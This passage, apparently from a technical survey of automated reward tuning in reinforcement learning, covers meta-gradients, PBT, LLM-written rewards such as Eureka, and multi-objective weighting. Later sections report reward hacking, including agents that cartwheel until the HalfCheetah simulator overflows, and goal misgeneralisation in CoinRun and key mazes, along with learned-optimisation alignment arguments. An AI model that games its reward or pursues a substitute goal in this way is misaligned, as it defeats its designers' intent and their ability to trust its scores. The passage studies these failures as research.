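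Their tests on five simulated bodies are more convincing, because they used the same settings for all five. To make learning harder, the simulator gave out the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The learned reward clearly helped on four bodies and hurt on the fifth, a four-legged "ant". A further test showed that the learned reward contained enough information about the task to train a policy by itself. Without the task's own reward, the policy did about as well as with both rewards on three bodies, worse on one, and better on another.

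### What one update can't show

A meta-gradient over one update measures only the immediate effect of changing a weight. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner docks in 60 per cent of attempts by driving straight at the dock. A longer route around the furniture works only 10 per cent of the time now, but would work 90 per cent of the time with practice. A higher exploration reward that sends the robot the long way in a tenth of attempts lowers its success rate from 60 to 55 per cent on the next update. The derivative is negative, so the program lowers the exploration reward, and the robot never gets enough practice on the longer route.

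PBT can make the same mistake, but in 2017 its workers trained for at least a million steps between checks. In Zheng and colleagues' Atari experiments, each update used 80 steps of play, five from each of 16 copies of the game. The estimated return extended further into the game, but the calculation counted only what the agent learned from a reward in one update.

Sparse goals cause a separate difficulty, because the program estimates ∂J_outer/∂θ' from the outer reward in recent episodes. If the robot has never docked, those rewards are all zero, and so is the estimate. The final goal then provides no useful signal for tuning the shaping weights, although the shaping rewards may still lead the robot to its first success.

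*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) derives the meta-gradient for the return over an agent's whole lifetime, which covers many episodes of learning. This longer horizon lets the reward encourage exploration that helps in later episodes, but the program has to trace each reward's effect through many more updates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the extra level of optimisation as one drawback of such methods.

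*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same two-level problem without the computationally heavy second derivatives that many methods need. It also notes that if several policies tie for best under a shaped reward, they must all have the same outer score, or the outer score of that reward has no single value. The vacuum cleaner with a bump weight of 0.083 violates this condition, because docking and staying put earn the same internal reward but only one of them achieves the goal.

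### Learning to ignore harmful shaping

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, started with a shaping term that somebody had already written, and asked how much of it to use. Their internal reward is

r(s,a) + z(s,a) × f(s,a)

where r is the true reward, f is the given shaping term, and z is a weight that can differ for every situation s and action a. The policy learns from the sum, and the outer loop changes z to increase the true reward. Unlike the fixed signs in capture the flag, z can become negative, which turns a bonus into a penalty.

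The main tests used a pole balanced on a cart. The only true reward was −1 when the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. The researchers first gave the agent a helpful shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. When the pushes were discrete, an agent without shaping reached about 170 steps, and agents with shaping came close to 200. When the pushes were continuous, two of the researchers' three methods raised the average shaping weight from 1, one to 1.5 and the other to 1.8.

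They then reversed the shaping, so that straightening the pole reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. Agents did badly throughout whether they used this reward as given or in a potential-based version, even though potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In the continuous version, the two meta-gradient methods made the weights negative and recovered to around 180 steps. The third method, which gives the policy the current weights as an extra input, reached 130.

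New agents that started with the weight functions from that test learned much faster and ended up performing better than agents without shaping. This is good evidence that the weights were useful to agents other than the one that produced them, but the task and the shaping reward were the same as before.

Weights that vary by situation didn't always improve on a single weight. When the shaping was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a version with one adjustable weight learned faster and performed better than all three main methods. It fell behind them only when the shaping was helpful on one side of the cart and harmful on the other. A designer who trusts a shaping term equally in all situations can therefore start with one weight.

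One of Hu and colleagues' methods counts only the latest update when calculating how the weight function affects the policy, while another also carries the derivative forward from earlier updates. Both reached similar results with the harmful shaping, so including earlier updates made little visible difference in this small task. It also takes more memory, because the program has to store how each policy parameter depends on each parameter of the weight function.

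*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) objects that Hu and colleagues' method needs a useful shaping reward to begin with. The reversed reward doesn't refute this, because it contained the same information as the helpful one, with the sign changed. Hu and colleagues' methods also did better than the alternatives with random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. With a separate weight for every situation and action, though, the program can turn almost any non-zero term into a different reward. It can't change a term that is zero, so the objection matters most for shaping that covers only a few events.

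### Treating the learner as a black box

All the methods so far in this section require knowing how the reward changes the policy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) relaxes this requirement with a simplified model of the learner, which gives a similar update that works with any kind of agent. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, drop the requirement. They treat the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives the first agent, and its own reward is how well the first agent does over that agent's lifetime.

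The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a position, close a door or press a button. Each new policy had a lifetime of 4,000 steps, or eight attempts. The reward agent updated itself after 30 such lifetimes. It had a memory, so it could base each reward on everything the policy had done so far.

On new positions of the door, button or target, policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than policies trained on the task's hand-written shaped reward. Policies trained on success alone made little or no progress. After the reward agent trained on ten types of task, its rewards still improved policies on five new types, but success rates were considerably lower.

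Pappalardo and colleagues explain the trade-off between their method and meta-gradients, though they did not compare the two directly. Their method needs no derivatives through the learner, so it is simpler and works with any learning algorithm. But it has to find the effect of each reward by trial and error, which can make its estimates noisier, and it needs many related tasks to train on.

Their outer score also differed from the final goal. The reward agent observed only success or failure, but the researchers trained it to increase the hand-written shaped reward, so the designers' shaping still influenced the result through the outer loop.

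*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) evolves a loss, the quantity that a network learns to reduce, instead of a reward. The method makes random changes to the loss, trains a policy on each version, and moves the loss towards the changes that led to the highest final returns. Because the outer score is the policy's performance after training, this avoids the one-update bias, but every test of a loss requires a complete training run.

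### Searching over complete training runs

Faust and colleagues searched for reward weights for four simulated bodies by training agents to completion, up to 1,000 per search and 100 at a time. After the first batch, they used a statistical model to choose new weights based on the scores of finished agents. With 100 computers, the search takes about ten times as long as training one agent.

Their inner loop used the weighted terms of each task's standard reward, and their outer score was the distance travelled or height reached. They also ran searches that kept the standard reward and tuned the learning rate, discount factor and other learning settings. With the learning algorithm SAC, tuning the reward did better than tuning these settings on all four bodies, by a little on the simpler ones and by 489 per cent on Humanoid. With PPO, another common algorithm, it did better on only two.

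The choice of outer score also affected how the humanoid moved. In a task where it has to stand up, it didn't fully learn to stand with either score. It repeatedly jumped and fell when the search used the standard reward as its outer score, and rose steadily to just above kneeling when the search used height.

Faust and colleagues suggest that tuning the reward may be a better use of a limited budget than tuning the learning settings. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tested whether designers should choose between the two. They used DEHB, the evolutionary method from the previous section, to tune the reward weights, the learning settings, or both, with a budget equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC.

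Each search ranked its candidates on three seeds. The researchers repeated every search five times and trained ten new agents with each winner. The table gives typical scores for the new agents. The Lunar Lander score is landing time, so lower is better. In Wipe, a robot arm cleans a table, and 142 is the highest possible score.

| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Reward weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
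|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning the learning settings and reward weights together gave clear gains on Humanoid and Wipe. On Ant and Lunar Lander, it was generally no better than tuning only the more useful of the two. Which one was more useful varied, even on the same task. On Humanoid, it was the learning settings with PPO and the reward weights with SAC, so a designer could not have known in advance which to tune.

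Dierkes and colleagues also mapped how reward weights interact with learning settings in Lunar Lander. For each of several pairs of one weight and one learning setting, they trained agents on 10,000 combinations of values, with ten seeds per combination. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the learning settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly did and was mostly close to zero. This supports Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward can work with one algorithm's settings and fail with another's, but it also shows that some weights don't need retuning when the learning settings change.

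Joint tuning therefore isn't always necessary, but it seems to require little extra computation. With SAC, the joint search usually matched the best single search after about a third of its budget, even though it had more settings to tune. It also didn't need good defaults for the settings that a single search leaves fixed, which matters for a new task.

In a control experiment, the researchers chose reward weights at random and let DEHB tune only the learning settings. On Humanoid with SAC, this scored 5,913, compared with 6,033 when DEHB chose both. On Wipe, the scores were 134 and 136. Trying different reward weights clearly helped on Humanoid, but choosing them with DEHB instead of at random added little.

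The searches varied each weight between zero and the next power of ten above its default, or over the same range below zero for a penalty. The designers chose the terms and their rough scale by judgement, but the program could switch off any tuned term by setting its weight to zero.

Dierkes and colleagues also changed the outer score to the average result minus the standard deviation, to favour policies that perform consistently. On Humanoid with SAC, the average rose slightly to 6,103, and the variation between attempts fell from 12 per cent of the average to 1 per cent. On Wipe, the change didn't make the results more stable.

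The weights from these searches are easier to reuse than a PBT schedule, because every agent in the search learned from fixed weights. The ten new agents were a direct test of this. The weights will probably still need some tuning for a different learning algorithm.

### Rewards written by a language model

Changing weights can't help if the reward is missing a term. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4, a language model, write the reward itself. The loop works as follows:

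1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward can use, such as the positions of fingertips.
2. It writes 16 reward programs.
3. An agent trains on each program that runs without errors, and the loop scores the trained agent with a fitness function F.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, with a summary of how F and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

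The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each per task, for up to 400 training runs per task. The outer score, F, came with the benchmark. It was success or failure for 20 tasks with two robot hands, and a task-specific measure for nine other tasks. GPT-4 never trained on F, but its reports included F's values.

An example from the paper shows changes that PBT could not make. In a task where a hand turns an object, an early program mistakenly rewarded distance between the fingertips and the object. A later version rewarded closeness instead, increased the sharpness of the reward for turning from 20 to 30, and added a term called a penalty on fast rotation.

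That penalty is about 0.2 when the object's turning speed first exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the speed rises, to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. An agent can therefore avoid most of the penalty by spinning the object faster. This may have helped the hand turn objects quickly, but a designer who read only the term's name would expect it to discourage fast spinning. The outer loop selects programs by their scores, so it does not correct misleading names.

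### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's best programs outperformed rewards written by the benchmarks' designers on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. In the more detailed results, Eureka matched or outperformed the designers on all nine of the varied tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 out of 29, or 83 per cent, so the reported 83 per cent appears to include ties.

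The researchers trained five new agents on each final reward, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the results. They also kept learning settings that others had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka picked its final reward from up to 400 candidates, and nobody spent 400 runs tuning the weights of the human rewards. The results therefore show that the whole search can beat expert rewards as published, but not how much of the gain required new reward terms.

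Repeated revision helped, as two rounds of 16 programs worked better than 32 programs written at once. While F can show that a reward failed, the values of the reward's individual terms help to show why. On the nine varied tasks, giving GPT-4 only the values of F lowered the average score by 28.6 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with the human ones. Most correlated only weakly, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the human rewards, yet agents trained on them scored significantly better than agents trained on the human rewards.

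Two rewards can disagree at most moments and still teach the same behavior. Suppose one robot vacuum gets more reward the closer it is to its dock, while another gets a large bonus for docking and a small reward for speed. The second robot drives fast across open rooms and slows down near the dock, so before it docks, its reward is highest where the first robot's is lowest. Both robots may still learn to dock. Resemblance to a human-designed reward is therefore a poor test of a new reward, and the trained agent's performance is a better one.

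Starting the search from a human-designed reward instead of from scratch produced a better reward than both the human one and the ordinary Eureka one on every task the researchers tried. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into rewards.

Agents sometimes failed even with a good reward. In a pen-spinning task, agents trained directly on a Eureka reward couldn't complete a single cycle, but they succeeded when they first practised turning the pen to random positions with the same reward.

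### Searches that followed Eureka

Later methods mainly try to get more from each training run, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes several of them. ROSKA (2025) avoids training a new policy from scratch for every reward. R* (2025) makes a quarter of its new reward programs by inserting a term from one earlier reward into another, without calling the language model. It sets the numbers in each reward program separately. The language model writes small programs that compare pieces of an agent's behaviour, and R* adjusts the numbers to agree with those comparisons. Part of the tuning therefore follows the language model's judgement of behaviour instead of the final score.

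Another 2025 method in the same survey, similar to PBT, trains a population of agents, each with its own reward program. From time to time, a language model rewrites the less successful rewards based on the best one, and their agents restart from the best agent. The copying step is the same as in PBT, but the language model's rewrites replace the random changes. This takes far fewer training steps than training from scratch for every program, but it may discard a reward whose benefits take longer to appear.

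Others change how the search chooses its next program. *RF-Agent* (2026) treats the choice as a tree search, so it can return to an earlier branch instead of always revising the latest best program. *R²E* (2026) gives the language model several roles that work in parallel, to balance exploring new rewards with improving good ones. *RDA* (2026) has a model look at what the agent did and identify which part of the task the agent failed. The version of Eureka it was compared with, which used GPT-5, received only statistics about the reward terms. The difference could matter for a reward like the misleading rotation penalty, whose effect is easier to see in the movement than in an average.

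The size of the search can vary widely. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a Eureka-style search with GPT-6 Astra that runs two rounds of two programs, for four candidates per search, compared with 80 in one of Eureka's searches. A stronger language model may need fewer attempts, but the number was chosen to match the training budget of the paper's other methods, so it is not evidence that four are enough.

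In that search, the language model also compared the candidates using the training statistics and task results, rather than leaving the choice to a fixed rule that picks the highest score. A racing method in the survey goes further and uses no fitness function during the search. One model describes video clips of two agents, another chooses the better agent, and a person comments on the winner. The approach can therefore be used for goals that are hard to measure, but the outer loop then selects for driving that the models judge to be good.

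When training takes a lot of compute, a designer may prefer to avoid it altogether. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) gives a language model the result of a single attempt before each revision, with no reinforcement learning in between. The paper describes this method as much faster and less compute-intensive than Eureka-style search, but with lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

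### Several rewards for one language model

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and another for a short one. They usually add the rewards together with fixed weights, so they have to decide how much each should count, as with the vacuum cleaner's progress and bumps.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during training, because some objectives take more learning than others. It presents two methods. The simpler one uses hypervolume, which measures how good a whole set of trade-offs is, and the other uses gradients to adjust the weights.

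To see what hypervolume measures, suppose accuracy and brevity each run from 0 to 1. A model with accuracy 0.6 and brevity 0.5 covers a rectangle of area 0.3. A second model with accuracy 0.5 and brevity 0.8 extends the covered area to 0.45, so it adds a useful alternative. A third with accuracy 0.55 and brevity 0.45 adds no area, because the first is better at both. An outer loop that uses this measure can favour weights that lead to new trade-offs without selecting one as the best.

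The paper tested both methods with several learning algorithms, datasets and model families. Both methods consistently beat fixed weights, finding better trade-offs and training more efficiently. But the gains were limited when objectives conflicted. With Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate. The paper leaves to future work which objective should take priority in such cases.

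Hypervolume is therefore another proxy for the final goal. It measures progress on the objectives the developers chose, so it can't show whether one of those objectives was a poor choice. Accuracy on questions with known answers is close to something users want. Length is a rougher proxy for clarity or low cost, and a better trade-off between accuracy and length may not make the answers more useful. How often people can solve their problems with the model's help might be a more independent outer score, but it would be slower and more expensive to measure.

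*SAW* (2026) also changes the weights during training, because language models master some rewards sooner than others and an almost mastered reward contains little information beyond noise. A common training method makes this worse by rescaling each reward within a group of answers. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the other one gets a rescaled format score of about −3.9. If half the answers are correct, a wrong one gets only −1 for correctness. With equal weights, the formatting error would count almost four times as much as a wrong answer.

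SAW adjusts the reward weights as the model learns, without the several extra calculations per training step that many gradient-based methods need. This can keep the model learning from rewards it has not yet learned to earn. SAW does not test whether those rewards are worth learning, and a badly chosen reward that is hard to learn could keep its influence for longer.

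## What human bias remains

The bias in hand-tuned rewards comes from four separate choices, and a search over reward weights corrects only some of them. Jaderberg and colleagues write that their capture-the-flag framework "makes minimal assumptions about the game structure", but even a search like theirs depends on decisions that people make before it starts.

| Choice | Vacuum cleaner example | What the search can correct |
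|---|---|---|
| Which reward terms exist | progress and bumps | it can shrink a useless term, but not add a missing one |
| What range each weight may take | between 0.01 and 10 | it can find a good value inside the range |
| What the outer score measures | share of attempts that end on the dock | nothing |
| In which situations the program measures it | one flat, with the furniture in its usual place | nothing |

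If the dock is behind a door that the robot has to push open, no combination of weights on progress and bumps will reward it for pushing. A language model that writes rewards could add the missing term if the simulator records whether the door is open. The range of weights can also exclude the right one, as in capture the flag, where PBT could not turn a reward into a penalty.

Some reward terms contain implicit weights. In the robot-hand study, Petrenko and colleagues tracked four points on the surface of each box and counted a reorientation as successful when all four were within 1 cm of their targets. This combines errors in position and angle into one distance, so the designers didn't need a separate weight for each, but it also fixes how much the angle matters. A point 15 cm from the axis of rotation moves 1 cm when the box turns about 4 degrees, while a point 1.5 cm from the axis moves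 that far only after a turn of about 39 degrees. The same tolerance therefore allows much less angular error for a large box than for a small one, and PBT had no setting that could change this.

The search can't correct the outer score or the choice of test situations, because it has no other information about which agents are better. If either is wrong, a more thorough search may just find agents that take better advantage of the mistake.

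### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this can happen. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π', that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

If the outer score J₁ differs from what the designer wants, J₂, replacing a policy π with another policy π' can raise J₁ while lowering J₂.

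One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value to the owner, and the score gives points for each room cleaned.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Points in the score | Can a higher score mean a worse result? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes, cleaning only the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms |
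| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning only the kitchen |

The last two rows use the same score, but its safety depends on whether the kitchen is worth 2 or 3. A designer may not know the true values that precisely.

The two safe rows also assume that the robot's choice of rooms is never random. In the first row, a robot that cleans only the attic has a score of 1 and a true value of 1. Suppose another robot cleans all three rooms with probability 5/12 and otherwise does nothing. Its average score is 5/12 × 2 = 0.83, and its average true value is 5/12 × 3 = 1.25. The first robot has the higher score, although the second is worth more to the owner.

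Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If we allow every policy, including random ones, a score avoids it only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same value. Considering only policies near the highest possible score doesn't help. The proof covers finite environments and measures that are expected sums of rewards, so it doesn't directly apply to an Elo rating.

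The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always a score that differs from the true ranking, for example by simplifying it, without reversing the order of any pair. An outer loop compares a finite number of agents, but the designer must choose the score before those agents exist and so can't check it against them.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. Under it, a score is hackable even if the only policies it underrates are ones that training would never find. Their example is a dishwashing agent that might solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable score doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

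*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by the result of optimisation. The definition assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy reward correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For an outer loop, a natural base policy would be the agent trained with the designer's original weights. The search has made things worse if the tuned agent docks more often than that agent but is less useful to its owner.

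*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to show that, under the assumptions of its main theorem, the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. This guarantee is useful, but a reward can satisfy it and still misrank many pairs of policies.

### Cartwheels in a physics simulator

Better tuning can expose a flaw that weaker agents never reach. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated body had to run to the right as fast as possible. The search tuned settings of the model and the planner, not reward weights, and ranked agents by their average return over the last three trials.

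Some of the tuned agents learned to cartwheel, which was so much faster than running that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow. When PBT tuned the model's settings, its five best agents reached an average return of around 50,000, and tuning improved on the hand-chosen settings about tenfold. The researchers stopped plotting a population's results once a third of its agents had crashed the simulator.

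Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this solution "exploitative" in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*. They point out that researchers had come to use benchmark scores as a substitute for real-world performance.

A designer who only cared about speed might accept a cartwheel, but not a speed that depends on a simulator fault. The score only measured rightward movement in the simulation, so it couldn't separate the two. Shaped rewards didn't cause the problem, so an outer loop that tuned reward weights by the same score could have favoured cartwheeling too.

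Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of PBT that returned agents to an earlier point in training when their performance dropped. When this version tuned the planner's settings, the whole population reliably learned to run fast, and no agents learned to cartwheel. Most ended with a return of around 10,000. An agent has to stumble and fall before it can learn to cartwheel, and the search kept replacing agents that fell. PBT's greediness makes it miss better policies and can also make it miss exploits, but a designer can't rely on that.

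### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Even with a correct reward and a correct outer score, an agent may learn a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

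Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with a coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They could still avoid obstacles, but they used that skill to reach the wrong place. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Agents heading right often run into the coin by accident. According to the paper, the trained agent plausibly did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

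Suppose PBT trains 30 such agents and ranks them by how often they get the coin in the training levels. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand wall get the same score, so PBT can't select one over the other. Changing the reward weights wouldn't help, because the reward already depends only on getting the coin.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to training on game events. An agent in a maze collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. The researchers trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

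To see why selection would miss this, suppose each key or chest takes ten steps to reach, and an episode lasts 80 steps. One agent collects all the keys first, while another opens a chest after each key.

| Maze | Keys first | One key, then one chest |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 4 keys, 8 chests | 4 chests opened | 4 chests opened |
| Test: 8 keys, 4 chests | 0 chests opened | 4 chests opened |

An outer loop that counts opened chests in the training mazes would rank the two agents equally. If the designer had added a reward for picking up keys, the search might also keep a large weight on that reward, since every key in those mazes leads to a chest.

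Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that give more frequent feedback than the real one. Designers choose shaping terms because they give frequent feedback. An agent trained to pick up flags might therefore keep picking them up in a version of the game where this no longer helps the team win, although Jaderberg and colleagues did not test this.

An agent's reward and predictions don't always show what it has learned. In CoinRun, the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. The policy had learned something different. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, moving away from the position its critic rated most highly.

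Sometimes the training task doesn't settle what the right goal is. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (in 102 trials), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and every training maze was consistent with both goals.

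In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that episode length can matter too. In one of their grid worlds, agents get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and −1 for being caught by a monster. A shield destroys the next monster that attacks, but picking one up earns no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby, so they learned to look for shields. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did almost as well as those trained on 200.

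An agent can also create the new situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, an agent earns reward by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more are left. At first the agent was so unskilled that cutting faster always earned more reward. It improved until it had cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing. PBT could encourage the same overcutting if it ranked agents just before the trees ran out.

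### The comparison with evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compare this problem with human evolution. As a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. But people mostly don't care how common their genes are, and pursuing their own goals can lead them to pass on fewer, for example when they decide not to have children. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with the human desire for rich food.

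Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment problem" for the gap between what the designers want and the objective they train on. If the trained system itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, there is also an inner alignment problem, which is the gap between the training objective and the one the system pursues. They imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might still go to the doors or go to other red objects instead.

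Tuning reward weights helps with part of the outer problem by bringing the internal reward closer to the outer score, but it can't close the gap between that score and what the designers want. PBT also copies whole networks, so it can remove agents that have learned the wrong goal, though only if they do worse in evaluation.

In Ackley and Littman's artificial world, evolution shaped the signals that agents learned from, so in a comparison with reward tuning, a taste for rich food would correspond to a reward weight. Hubinger and colleagues instead compare human desires to goals inside the trained system. An outer loop could lower a reward weight in a later round of training, but a goal that the system has already learned might remain.

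Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. They present it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch is possible. We can't infer from one case how often a mismatch will occur in machine learning or how serious it will be.

Unlike PBT, however, evolution has no designer who can test an organism in new surroundings and then change the selection criteria. Children inherit their parents' genes, not their trained brains, while PBT copies the trained network directly and can select on what it does. People can also plan for goals they have never achieved before, which a small game-playing network may not be able to do. Langosco and colleagues point out that their experiments don't show that the agents search internally for ways to achieve a goal, and goal misgeneralisation can happen without such a search.

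The experiments with coins and keys are therefore better evidence about trained agents than the comparison with evolution is. They show directly that agents can learn a substitute goal, and researchers can change the training and measure the effect.

### Penalties worth keeping

Some human bias may be worth keeping, because some hand-set terms reflect things that the designer wants but the outer score leaves out. A penalty for force may protect people nearby, and a penalty for energy use may keep a battery from running down. If agents score higher without such a penalty, the search will tend to weaken it.

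In the earlier example, a bump weight of 0.1 kept the robot from driving between the chair legs to its dock. An outer loop that measured docking would lower the weight until the robot docked. That corrects a mistake if the penalty was only meant to help the robot learn, but if the chairs are antiques, it removes the one thing protecting them. The outer loop can't distinguish these cases because the docking rate is the same in both.

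Designers can keep a penalty's weight out of the search, as Petrenko and colleagues did for fast joint movement. But a fixed weight can still lose influence if the search raises the others. In the settings they published, the success bonus rose by 32 per cent while the penalty's weight stayed the same, so the penalty fell by about a quarter relative to the bonus. Even with the penalty, their agents moved too aggressively for real robots.

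A limit outside the reward gives firmer protection. A motor controller can cap a robot's speed whatever the policy outputs, and no change in the reward weights can raise the cap. Somebody still has to choose the cap, and may set it too low for the robot to do its job or too high to prevent damage.

Another option is to set a constraint, such as the highest docking rate with no more than five bumps per attempt on average. Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to simply maximising a reward. A program can adjust the bump weight to meet the limit instead of to raise the docking rate:

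new w₂ = old w₂ + η × (average bumps − 5), but never below zero

Here η is a small positive step size. The penalty rises while the robot averages more than five bumps per attempt and falls when it averages fewer. People no longer have to choose the weight, but they still have to choose the limit, define a bump, and decide whether limiting the average is good enough. The robot could average five bumps by having 50 in one attempt out of ten and none in the rest.

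A designer who doesn't want to choose a limit in advance can use several outer scores. Suppose that a search produces four robots:

| Robot | Docking rate | Average bumps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 12 |
| B | 90% | 4 |
| C | 80% | 1 |
| D | 75% | 6 |

The program can discard D, because B docks more often with fewer bumps. It can't choose between the other three unless someone specifies how much a bump matters. Going from A to B avoids eight bumps but lowers the docking rate by 5 percentage points, and going from B to C avoids another three but lowers it by 10. An owner with sturdy furniture might choose A, while one with antiques might choose C. This lets people decide after they see the actual trade-off, but it helps only with things they thought to measure.

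### Making the criterion explicit

Even with all these choices left to people, tuning by results has an advantage over tuning by hand because the designer has to write down what counts as success. When someone adjusts weights until a robot looks right, part of the standard stays in their head, and another designer may apply a different one. Anyone can read an outer score, notice that it leaves out bumps, and ask for a change. The search can then retune all the weights to the new score without anyone working out how each one should change.

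A written score can also leave out things a person would see immediately. Someone watching HalfCheetah would notice that it was cartwheeling, but the score showed only that it was very fast. It makes sense for people to watch the agents that a search selects, especially if their scores suddenly improve.

Held-out tests, which the designer doesn't use for training or selection, can catch some of the other failures. Testing on new random seeds, as Eimer and colleagues recommend, checks whether a result depended on luck. But new seeds wouldn't have revealed the problem in CoinRun if the coin had stayed at the end of every level. To reveal that kind of problem, the test has to change the situation, by moving the coin or changing the number of keys.

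Once a test has revealed a problem, adding a little variety to training can sometimes fix it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But this isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the reward at random within larger and larger areas around the corner, performance improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

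Capture the flag had more variety from the start, because Jaderberg and colleagues generated a new map for every match. Even so, two professional testers won a quarter of their matches after twelve hours of practice against the same pair of agents. Agents that do well on average across many situations may still have weaknesses that a persistent opponent can exploit.

A held-out test loses some of its value once designers use it to choose between agents or change the reward, because it becomes part of the selection process. They then need new situations for the next independent test. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The same precaution makes sense for tuned reward weights. Designers still have to guess what might differ after deployment, such as the position of a coin or the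 colour of a door, and a test can only reveal failures caused by the differences they include.
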